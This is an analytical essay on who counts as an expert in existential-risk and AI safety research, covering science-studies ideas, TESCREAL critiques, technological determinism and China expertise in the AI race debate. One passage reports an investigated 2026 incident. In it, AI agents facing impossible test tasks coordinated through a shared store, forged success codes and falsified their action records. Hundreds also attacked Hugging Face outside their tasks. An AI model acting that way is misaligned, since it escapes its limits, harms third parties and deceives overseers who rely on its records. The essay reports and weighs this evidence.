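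Nuclear specialists rarely judge the importance of nuclear war by whether it could cause extinction. Scouras called it careless to describe nuclear war as an existential risk, but he still considers it a global catastrophic risk that governments have to manage. A specialist who decided that extinction was impossible would have almost as much reason as before to work on arms control, while a strong longtermist who decided the same could have reason to work on something else.

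A one in ten chance of a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity gives the average person about a 1% chance of dying in one. The 80,000 Hours guide argues that this risk would make nuclear war one of the world's most pressing problems even if it posed no existential risk.

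## How do science and technology scholars explain who counts as an expert?

Scholars in science and technology studies, the social study of how people make scientific knowledge, technology and expert authority, think an expert needs recognition as well as knowledge. Governments, funders and journalists have to accept the person's claim to know, and rivals usually want the same recognition. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, for example, a career in arms control was enough to make someone a nuclear specialist, although some of the questions depended on knowledge of soot and wheat. These scholars would want to know how people with that background became the ones others ask.

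### The boundary around AI safety

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term "boundary-work" for scientists' efforts to separate science from everything else. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), he argued that the boundary helps scientists gain authority and careers, justify denying both to "pseudoscientists", and protect their research from political interference.

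One of his examples is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall. When Tyndall argued with clergymen, he described science as practical and based on observation. Engineers were more obviously practical than he was, so when he compared science with engineering, he described science as a search for theoretical knowledge. Both descriptions were partly true, but he chose between them depending on whom he was competing with.

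AI researchers similarly disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider defining it as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. By this definition, someone who studies racial bias in hiring software works on AI safety. Many people in the field describe their goal as preventing catastrophes from future systems, which implies that she doesn't. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the broader definition would be more useful.

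The division also affects who works with whom. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed a network of more than 6,000 papers and found that safety and ethics researchers mostly collaborate within their own group, with only fragile links between them. People tend to work with colleagues who share their questions, so this doesn't show that either group set out to exclude the other. But an official who wants advice on the dangers of AI may hear mainly about extinction or mainly about discrimination, depending on which group they ask.

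### Visions of the future

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the idea of a "sociotechnical imaginary", a vision of a desirable technological future that institutions share and act on. In 2009 they compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials saw their job mainly as containing a dangerous technology, while South Korean officials saw nuclear power as a way to develop the nation. A government that wants to contain reactors will listen to safety regulators, while one that wants development may listen more to engineers and planners.

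*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) applies the idea to companies by comparing two essays from late 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman of OpenAI and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The essays differ in style, but Barkett finds the same rhetorical strategy in both, one that gives the companies authority over the technological future. The comparison shows how these executives present themselves, but not whether readers accept that authority. They may well not, because a study by Bakiner of 302 responses to the draft EU AI Act, discussed in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), found that different groups had conflicting visions of AI.

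Jasanoff also proposed a way to make decisions when experts can't predict the consequences of a technology. Jasanoff (2003), in *Technologies of Humility*, asks governments to look at framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning, and to involve citizens as well as experts. Her four headings suggest some questions about Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon":

- Framing: why treat the problem as a few murderous individuals, when it could also be the companies and laboratories that make dangerous tools easy to obtain?
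- Vulnerability: who would suffer most if an officer misread a recording?
- Distribution: whom would the system protect, and whom would officers watch most closely?
- Learning: if a year without attacks counted as success, how would anyone discover that the system was useless?

Nobody needs training in probability to ask these questions, and an expert who begins by estimating the number of potential attackers could easily miss them. However, the questions don't tell a government how to choose between surveillance and a serious risk of mass murder. Learning is also the least helpful of the four for extinction, because no one would be left to learn from it.

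### How AI safety became a community

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how people in AI safety produce and spread knowledge. An "epistemic culture" is a group's shared way of deciding what it knows. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina developed the idea by comparing particle physicists with molecular biologists.

Ahmed's team examined four kinds of activity: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single "epistemic community" with shared values and methods. Its activities reinforce one another, as career advisers and forums bring in new people, some of whom write papers that the forums then discuss. Members who take jobs in technology companies, universities and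 policy organisations spread the community's ideas to people who have never visited its forums.

The paper illustrates recruitment with a hypothetical computer science student in the United States. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and debates AI online. She decides to work on reducing AI's risks and takes a job at a company that builds language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the same forums. At every stage she is likely to meet people who already share her concern. Because the example is hypothetical, it doesn't show how many people follow this route or how many leave along the way.

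Money also helped the community grow. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, supported many of the community's organisations and projects. The fund also announced large prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of the risk from AI. This invited disagreement, but critics had to argue on the fund's terms. The fund dissolved after Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt that year, but Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong".

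*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites Ahmed's study, which it calls an ethnography, as evidence that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, has unusual influence on policy for its size, and risks becoming a monoculture. It proposes a code under which researchers would have to publish their materials and report attempts to make a system misbehave. Outsiders could then check a claim without knowing the person who made it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* raises a similar concern, that researchers who built their own institutions outside universities may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its burdens.

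Other evidence suggests that people in the field agree less than "a single community" implies. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts. Many held the traditional view that the main danger is a takeover by misaligned AI, but more of them opposed such standard views than the interviewer had expected. The sample is small, and its findings are compatible with Ahmed's, because people can share a culture and still disagree, as particle physicists constantly do about which theories are right.

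Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left rival communities for others to study, so they can't show that AI safety is more close-knit than AI ethics or any other new field. An account of recruitment also doesn't show that the recruits are mistaken. David Bloor, another sociologist of science, argued in the 1970s that scholars should explain true and false beliefs in the same way. Someone could write a similar account of how a student becomes a climate scientist, and it wouldn't cast doubt on global warming.

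### From transhumanism to existential risk

Apolline Taillandier, who studies the history of political thought, traces some of the community's ideas back several decades in *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales* (2021). Her sources, mainly American and from the 1960s onwards, discuss nanotechnology, artificial superintelligence, and freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. She finds three distinct conceptions of the posthuman future, so transhumanists shared hopes of a grand human destiny but did not agree on what it would be.

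Transhumanists also differed in their politics. In *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, Taillandier identifies libertarian, liberal and conservative versions of transhumanism. Some transhumanists imagined a revolution, and others a gradual improvement through the ethical use of technology. Preventing existential risk became another way to justify the project, because civilisation and intelligence had to survive for any of these futures to happen.

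Gleiberman, in a working paper from the University of Antwerp, describes this change as a strategy in which effective altruists turned transhumanist optimism into a concern with safety while still advocating the creation of the same technologies. A historian can see from texts that the emphasis changed, but needs other evidence to show that people planned it, because some of them may have changed their minds. The title of Taillandier's first article comes from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who then wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. He later decided that it would probably kill everyone, and in 2023 he called for a worldwide halt to the most powerful AI systems.

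Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres make a more sweeping argument about where these ideas came from. They use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism (an optimistic American branch of transhumanism), singularitarianism (the expectation of a sudden leap in machine intelligence), cosmism (the hope of spreading through space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Their argument, as DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, introduces it, is meant to explain why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It has four steps:

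1. Engineers can test a system with a defined purpose, but nobody has defined AGI well enough to test whether it is safe.
2. Companies pursue it anyway because influential people believe in some of the TESCREAL ideologies, which promise a technological utopia.
3. These ideologies descend from the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century.
4. Eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes persist among people building AGI, whose products harm marginalised groups and concentrate power.

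Solid historical evidence supports part of the third step. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also a leading member of the British Eugenics Society. But an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed correlation and regression partly to study heredity for eugenic purposes, and medical researchers still use both methods because they work. Likewise, Huxley's eugenics has no bearing on whether people could control a very capable machine.

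History matters more when a conclusion rests on values or personal judgement. If a writer ranks some future lives as better than others, as some transhumanists do, a reader who knows what eugenicists did with such rankings has good reason to look closely at who is making them. The fourth step needs evidence from the present, such as how AI companies hire people or whom their products harm. The first step is an engineering argument, so the history of eugenics doesn't affect how strong it is.

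The TESCREAL label also groups people who want very different things. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether it is informative. Yudkowsky, who wants to stop superintelligence, and the executives trying to build it could both count as TESCREALists. Gebru and Torres can answer that both sides expect AI to decide humanity's future. That similarity is real, but it doesn't help predict whether someone will support a ban on superintelligence.

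### Is powerful technology inevitable?

*The Stories We Govern By* links stories about "unavoidable" AI, which go back to the early days of AI research, to a preference for governance by experts over wider democratic debate. If people believe superintelligence will arrive whatever they do, they have no reason to ask voters whether to build it, and technical experts seem the natural people to put in charge.

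AlgorithmWatch, an organisation in Berlin that studies automated systems, also finds technological determinism among leading proponents of AI, and quotes Altman's statement that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI. Strictly speaking, that statement falls short of technological determinism, because it is about what his company can do, and a government could still forbid the company to do it. Bostrom came closer in 2009, when he conjectured that people will eventually acquire every important capability that is possible, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops.

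In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) dispute the common claim that nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons, which seems to support determinism. Drawing on the history of nuclear programmes and the recollections of weapons designers, they conclude that much of what designers know is tacit, meaning skill and judgement that they can't fully write down. If one generation of designers retired without training the next, the knowledge would partly disappear, and a government that wanted the weapons again would have to reinvent some of it.

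Much of the work on the first atomic bomb was practical. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi write that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

Later programmes also took years. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs but didn't test a copy until 1949. This is only partial evidence for tacit knowledge, because Soviet engineers also had to produce the plutonium. A clearer case is an American warhead material code-named Fogbank. In the 2000s the government found that it had kept too few records to make Fogbank again and that nearly all the experienced staff had left, so recreating the material took years.

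MacKenzie and Spinardi call this uninvention "important (though qualified)". A country starting again would at least know that a bomb was possible. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, adds that making disarmament last would take more than losing the designers' skills. Governments would also have to dismantle the institutions and supplies behind the weapons and change what the weapons mean to people. AI may be harder to forget. Training large models takes tacit skill, but a finished model is a file that anyone with access can copy.

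Governments have also restricted weapons they still knew how to use. From 1967 to 1972, the United States seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to increase rainfall over North Vietnamese supply routes. After journalists exposed the programme, the United States and the Soviet Union helped negotiate a convention banning such methods, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1976. It prohibits hostile changes to the environment with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects but allows peaceful weather modification.

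The weather convention is a real case of restraint, but an easy one, since nobody had shown that rainmaking could win a war. Giving up a weapon that works is much harder. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme.

Allan Dafoe gave the most careful version of this reply in a 2015 article on technological determinism. He argued that economic and military competition can push societies in a common direction even if nobody wants it. A society that refuses a powerful technology may lose to one that adopts it, or copy its rival to avoid losing. Japan's rulers restricted guns for about two centuries while few foreigners could threaten them. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan began to buy and build modern weapons.

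Dafoe explains why restraint is difficult, but competition doesn't always prevent it. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around 1990, after its leaders decided they no longer needed them. A government's choice depends partly on whether it still feels threatened and whether it can check what its rivals are doing.

### Is AI risk mere speculation?

Critics of existential-risk research also try to draw a boundary when they describe its claims about AI as speculation. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) review the unstated assumptions behind these claims. They argue that speculation about the worst possible outcome hinders regulation of the harms AI does now, and that researchers should instead study how people build AI into institutions and technical systems.

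Some behaviour that once existed only in thought experiments has since occurred. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and analysed about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done.

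According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each had to work alone, and some had tasks that were accidentally impossible. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages in the software store they all used. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

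Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the codes that were supposed to prove success. They kept going because they wrongly expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained the codes. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would produce information for the group. Some learned to make their records show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7% of the records METR evaluated contained small falsifications of this kind. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked, even though they had recognised that the attack was outside their tasks.

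Dangerous AI behaviour is hard to dismiss as imaginary because AI agents have cooperated against their instructions, broken into another organisation's systems and tampered with the records people used to monitor them. Surveys of machine-learning researchers could show only that many specialists worried about such behaviour.

The report is still much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were trying to pass a test, and METR did not find that they wanted to harm people or take power. They depended on OpenAI's computers, and the attack wound down after many of their runs ended. A system that threatened humanity would have to keep operating when people tried to stop it, and be able to kill or permanently disempower almost everyone.

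A calculation shows how much such evidence should change an estimate. Suppose someone thought there was a 30% chance that capable agents would ever break their instructions in this way, a 10% chance that people would then fail to contain them, and a 10% chance that this failure would lead to extinction. Her overall estimate of the chance of extinction by this route was 0.3%. If the July attack raises the first figure to 100% and leaves the others unchanged, her estimate rises to 1%. She now has good reason to worry more, but most of the remaining disagreement is about whether people could contain the agents and whether a failure to do so would lead to extinction.

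The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in February, before the attack. It also separated present evidence from future danger. It concluded that AI systems could not yet escape human control but were improving in relevant ways, and noted that experts disagreed about how likely such an escape was.

The incident also partly supports Bareis and colleagues. OpenAI had given the agents impossible tasks and a software store that wasn't designed to keep users apart. Someone who studied only the models' abilities could have missed both. A sociologist of accidents like Perrow would probably have asked about the shared store first.

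Choosing investigators also means deciding who counts as an expert. OpenAI decided whom to admit, and METR and Redwood both grew out of the AI safety community that Ahmed and colleagues studied. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it limited quotations of the agents' raw reasoning to thirty passages. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It wrote that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where the report noted it. METR also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. These limits don't make the main findings doubtful, since OpenAI had little to gain from an exaggerated account, but sceptical outsiders can't yet check the findings against the full records.

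The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for deeper investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI may be able to correct the problem if one faulty training run was responsible, but other companies should expect similar attacks if capable agents tend to behave this way whenever they face an impossible task.

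## How much does the AI race debate suffer from a lack of China expertise?

People who want American companies to build advanced AI quickly often argue that China will build it first if those companies slow down. This is partly a claim about what the Chinese government wants, and the writers who popularized it in the debate about AI risk were not China specialists.

### Two influential accounts

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI before he published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), which claims that American laboratories are handing the key secrets of AGI to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter". In the chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage. He also argues that "China isn't at all out of the game yet", because its factories can make fairly advanced chips,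 it builds power stations much faster than the United States, and its spies could steal American algorithms.

Aschenbrenner argues that once China's leaders understand how much power superintelligence offers, they will make an all-out effort to get it. He relies mainly on English-language reporting and industry analysis, and makes little use of Chinese policy documents. His inference may be right, but it would apply to any large government, so it tells us little about how China in particular will act.

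*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. In it, China's leader is sceptical at first, preferring manufacturing and distrusting software companies. In mid-2026 he gives in to the hawks and starts to nationalise AI research, and Chinese spies later steal the leading American model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the scenario predicts a race without endorsing one. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, a critique from the University of Pennsylvania, quotes a passage about people who fear they will "catastrophically lose to China" if they stop, but the passage only describes their belief.

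The leader's early reluctance fits what China specialists were reporting in 2025, but his later conversion is a guess about how he would react to American progress. The scenario uses mostly English-language sources, and it covers China's computing power in much more depth than Party politics.

Similar ideas reached the American government. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and in 2025 the Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan. Congress created the commission to study China, so a lack of people working on China can't fully explain why the race story is popular.

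### What specialists found in Chinese sources

Jeffrey Ding was a graduate student at Oxford when he wrote *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), one of the first detailed studies of China's 2017 national AI plan. He described ministries, local governments and private companies as each having their own aims, which made the plan a poor guide to what any of them would do. He also compared the two countries' hardware, data, research and AI companies, and gave China a combined score of 17 against 33 for the United States. The scores depended on how he weighted these very different factors, but they were a useful correction to claims that China was about to take the lead.

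The plan's goal is also more ambiguous in Chinese than it can appear in English. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), which cites Ding, summarises the aim as "being the global leader in AI technology by 2030". The Chinese text says that AI in China should reach a "world-leading level" by then and that the country should become a *zhuyao* centre of AI innovation. *Zhuyao* can mean "main" or "major", and Chinese has no articles, so a translator must choose between "the world's main centre" and "a major world centre". Both goals are ambitious, but only the first requires China to surpass every other country.

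In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, traced how officials write the rules. The first draft of the 2023 rules for chatbots would have made companies guarantee that their training data was true. After Chinese scholars and companies objected, the final version asked companies only to take effective measures to improve the data. Someone who assumes that policy simply comes down from Xi Jinping would not expect that revision.

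In 2024 Sheehan reported that concern about extreme risks from AI was spreading among China's scientific and policy elite. In July that year, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that promotes international cooperation on AI safety, has tracked these developments in its *State of AI Safety in China* reports since 2023. It found that the number of Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI more than doubled in about a year.

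Concordia's reports are especially useful to people who can't read the Chinese originals, but the organisation has to keep good relations with Chinese institutions and wants foreigners to see those institutions as possible partners. Safety research also doesn't show that a country isn't racing, since American companies publish a great deal of it while competing as hard as they can.

### The case against the race story

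Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge made the best-known attack on the AI race story in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that the story began as "a fiction" and is still largely one. A race requires a rival who also wants to win, but he writes that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West, and that the existing race to AGI is mainly between companies headquartered in the United States.

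He also points out that many people who spread the story profit from it through investments and lighter regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on later research he co-wrote, gives the example of the investor Marc Andreessen. In an essay opposing AI safety regulation, Andreessen called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI".

Andreessen could be right about China even if he profits from saying so. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is stronger where he compares how people in the two countries describe their aims. He is one of the leading critics of the race story, but he trained in genomics, helped to build the Cambridge existential-risk centre and relied on other people's knowledge of China, so the debate does not simply divide existential-risk researchers from area specialists.

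A false belief that China is racing could help start a race, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model, hostility leads competitors to cut corners. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Aschenbrenner makes the dangerous world he describes more likely by treating AI as a matter of national survival. He could answer that if China really is racing, keeping quiet about it would also be dangerous.

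### Is the Chinese state racing to AGI?

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "race" to mean different things. China's government clearly wants the country to be a leading power in AI. Some Chinese companies want to build AGI, including DeepSeek, whose founder has said so repeatedly. Neither fact shows that the state has made AGI a national goal and is trying to reach it before the United States.

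There is some evidence that China is racing to develop AI. In 2023 Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed institute in Beijing, urged the government to treat general AI as seriously as it had once treated "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the Bank of China's promise of 1 trillion yuan for the AI industry and a report that the authorities had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States.

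Each of these has another explanation. Zhu was asking for a national programme, which suggests he thought there wasn't one yet. A state bank's money can pay for factory robots and ordinary chips. A government may restrict travel because it fears losing commercial secrets or seeing an executive arrested, and would have reason to even if nobody in China were working on AGI.

The evidence that the Chinese state isn't racing to build AGI is mostly about its priorities. When the Politburo, the roughly two dozen leaders at the top of the Party, held a study session on AI in April 2025, Xi told officials to direct the technology towards practical uses. The government's "AI Plus" plan of that August set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but no date for AGI. If the government had expected a single AI system to decide the balance of power within a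 few years, it would probably have organised its plan differently.

By late 2026 the evidence had not clearly changed. *AI 2027* has China's leader commit fully to AI in mid-2026, but in October *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still found that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Xi said at a conference in Shanghai in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). This is weak evidence of China's plans, because it comes from a diplomatic speech and a country that is behind has good reason to praise sharing.

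China is also close enough to compete. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States has an advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If China's leaders came to expect from superintelligence what Aschenbrenner expects, they could redirect an existing AI industry, which would be faster than building one from nothing. As of late 2026, there is much stronger evidence that China is pushing to develop and use AI, with some companies aiming at AGI, than that the state is racing to build AGI. That evidence is less useful for predicting what China will do in 2028.

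Ding raises a different doubt in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread a new technology through their whole economy, not always those that invented it. The United States overtook Britain partly because it trained large numbers of mechanical engineers. If AI is like electricity, being first to AGI may matter less than both sides of the debate suppose, and China's emphasis on practical uses could be the more serious form of competition. But Ding's history is a poor guide if the first superintelligence can quickly improve itself and disable its rivals, and we can't settle which of these is true by knowing more about China.

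### The word for "general"

In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to guarding against its risks. *Rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence", and *tongyong* means "general" or "general-purpose", as in a general-purpose chip. The whole phrase is the standard Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", such as a language model that can both translate a contract and write a poem.

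The first translation implies that China's most powerful officials endorsed AGI by name only five months after the release of ChatGPT, while the second implies that they had noticed chatbots and wanted Chinese companies to make good ones.

A specialist looks at how officials used the phrase elsewhere, because a dictionary won't settle its meaning here. A month after the Politburo meeting, the Beijing city government published measures to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng*, dealing with computing power, training data, large models and uses in areas such as medicine and government services. In this document the phrase covers AI that already existed. Zhu's institute, also in Beijing, has the same phrase in its name, but he uses it for machines with something like human understanding. The Politburo probably meant the phrase in the broader sense, because its members were reacting to the technology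 of the time, but its sentence was short enough that officials with either ambition could claim support from it.

This ambiguity can mislead in both directions. An American who always translates the phrase as "AGI" will mistake documents about customer-service software for evidence of a national commitment to AGI, while someone who always chooses "general-purpose AI" could miss a real change of policy. Counting how often the phrase appears in Party documents is therefore almost useless until someone has read them to determine which meaning applies.

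### One set of talks, two names

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold talks on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) gave them the plain name in its title. When the leaders met again in Washington in September, the two governments published accounts of the same agreement with different words for its subject:

| | American account | Chinese account |
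|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To discuss the risks and benefits of SI | To discuss the risks and benefits of AI |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| The new term | Both countries agreed to use it | China "respects" the American wording |

The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the change. The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* notes that Chinese officials neither confirmed nor denied this.

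The Chinese wording gives a better idea of what China had conceded. 香港中通社's *中國外交部：尊重美方“超級智能”提法* (2026), a Hong Kong news agency report, quotes the foreign ministry as saying that China respects the American *tifa*, or "formulation". Party officials take formulations seriously because using an approved phrase signals acceptance of the policy behind it. The ministry described "super intelligence" as the American side's formulation and kept using *rengong zhineng* ("artificial intelligence") itself, politely declining the term without contradicting the president.

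Readers also need to know how Washington defines its terms. The order that Trump signed on 29 September defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever American law already calls artificial intelligence, as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people have set, so a program that recommends films could qualify. Researchers since Bostrom have used "superintelligence" for machines that far surpass people, so someone who knows only their work might think that the two governments had begun negotiating over such machines. The order also gave officials 60 days to propose a new definition, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, so the meaning may change again.

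The confusion continued after the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it. The term could mean future machines that might escape human control, or the software that government offices already use.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) compares this with Xinhua's account, in which Xi proposed that the countries work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Xinhua's wording is broader and doesn't mention military decisions. The usual Chinese word for "security", *anquan*, also means "safety", so the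 risks could include accidents as well as spying and attacks. Bessent may have described a real private commitment, but his account isn't enough to establish a Chinese promise about weapons without confirmation from a Chinese official.

Zongyuan Zoe Liu, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, found a similar gap after the May meeting. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared the two governments' statements and concluded that each meant something different by the "strategic stability" both had promised. She called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity" because each side could present it at home as a success.

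This kind of ambiguity helps leaders reach an agreement but can be dangerous in an emergency. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need rules that make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to report to each other. For example, an AI agent from one country might break into a hospital's computers in the other. If American officials thought the channel was for AI that was out of control and Chinese officials thought it was for any harmful AI, one side might wait for a call that the other saw no reason to make.

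American officials also need to know whom to call in an emergency. China's nearest equivalent to the British and American AI safety institutes is an association of universities, laboratories and state research bodies that began work in 2025. It can represent China at meetings but cannot order a company to shut down a model. An official who mistook it for a regulator could lose valuable hours.

### How short is the supply?

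The clearest sign of a shortage is the fall in the number of Americans studying in China. The Institute of International Education counted nearly 15,000 in 2011–12 and about 11,600 in 2018–19. The number fell to 211 during the pandemic and was only 469 in 2022–23. It has risen since, but remains far below the roughly 277,000 Chinese students who were in the United States in 2023–24.

These figures measure expertise only indirectly, because few exchange students become specialists. They show how many people have had the chance to start acquiring it. Someone who would have gone to Beijing at 20 in 2021 might have been advising a government by the mid-2030s, so the effects of the missing years will mostly appear later.

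The US government has also cut funding for training. In 2011 Congress cut the Education Department's main language and area-studies programmes by about 40%, from roughly $126 million to $76 million a year. The first Trump administration ended the Fulbright exchange programme with China in 2020, and in September 2025 the Education Department cancelled that year's grants for university area-studies centres and language fellowships. The Education Department programmes cover every region of the world, so only part of those cuts affected China studies.

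China specialists at AI policy institutes are harder to count, because no organisation reports their number each year and the institutes use the title differently. Someone can work on export controls for years without reading Chinese, and a translator may not have "China" in her job title. But the texts that made the race story famous in the AI-risk debate, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, have six authors between them, and none had made a career of studying China.

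The main shortage is of people who combine Chinese language skills with technical knowledge and experience of Chinese institutions. Many AI researchers in the United States grew up in China and can easily read a Politburo statement, but they don't necessarily know how the Party drafts one. Those who do may find that suspicion of their background keeps them out of government work. A think tank that needs all three qualifications has far fewer candidates than it would if it needed only a Chinese speaker.

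### Would more specialists settle the argument?

Existential-risk researchers gave some attention to China specialists. Bostrom's institute at Oxford published Ding's report in 2018, and the *AGI Safety Literature Review* cited it within about two months, along with work by Elsa Kania, who studies the Chinese military. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy paid to set up, has translated hundreds of Chinese documents on technology and put them online. Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* could therefore have drawn on a good deal of Chinese material in English. Their neglect of it looks more like a choice about which evidence mattered than a lack of access.

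Specialists who read the same documents also disagree, so hiring more of them might not settle the argument. William Hannas, a linguist at that centre who used to work for the CIA, and his co-authors argued in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025) that China is seriously pursuing general AI. They found Chinese scientists who doubted that language models alone would produce it and were working on other methods, such as robots that learn by acting in the world or systems modelled on the brain. On their reading, Americans who look only for a Chinese copy of OpenAI could miss the real effort. Sheehan and Ding put more weight on bureaucratic rivalry and practical uses.

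Official texts may also hide what leaders intend. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that China has a secret state programme to reach AGI first. She expects public documents to contain no sign of such a programme 70% of the time if it exists and 95% of the time if it doesn't. Finding no sign should lower her estimate only to about 16%. Someone who reads Chinese can be more confident that the documents contain no sign, but that doesn't make the absence much stronger evidence against a programme.

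Other sources can help where documents fail. In 2021 American researchers used commercial satellite photographs to find more than 100 new missile silos, which the government had not announced, in the desert near Yumen in north-western China. A state racing to build AGI would need chips, electricity and very large buildings, and engineers who have never studied Chinese may be the best people to find them. They would still need someone who knows China to work out which company or ministry was behind a new data centre, and whether it was being used to train a frontier model or store a city's traffic records.

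## Were the missing disciplines kept out, or did they stay away?

The writers who made the AI race story famous could have read China specialists' work in English. Other disciplines may be missing from existential-risk research for different reasons. People in the field may have turned researchers from those disciplines away, the researchers may never have wanted to join, or they may be doing relevant work that people in the field don't read. Critics usually emphasise rejection, and much of their evidence concerns money.

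### Who pays for the research

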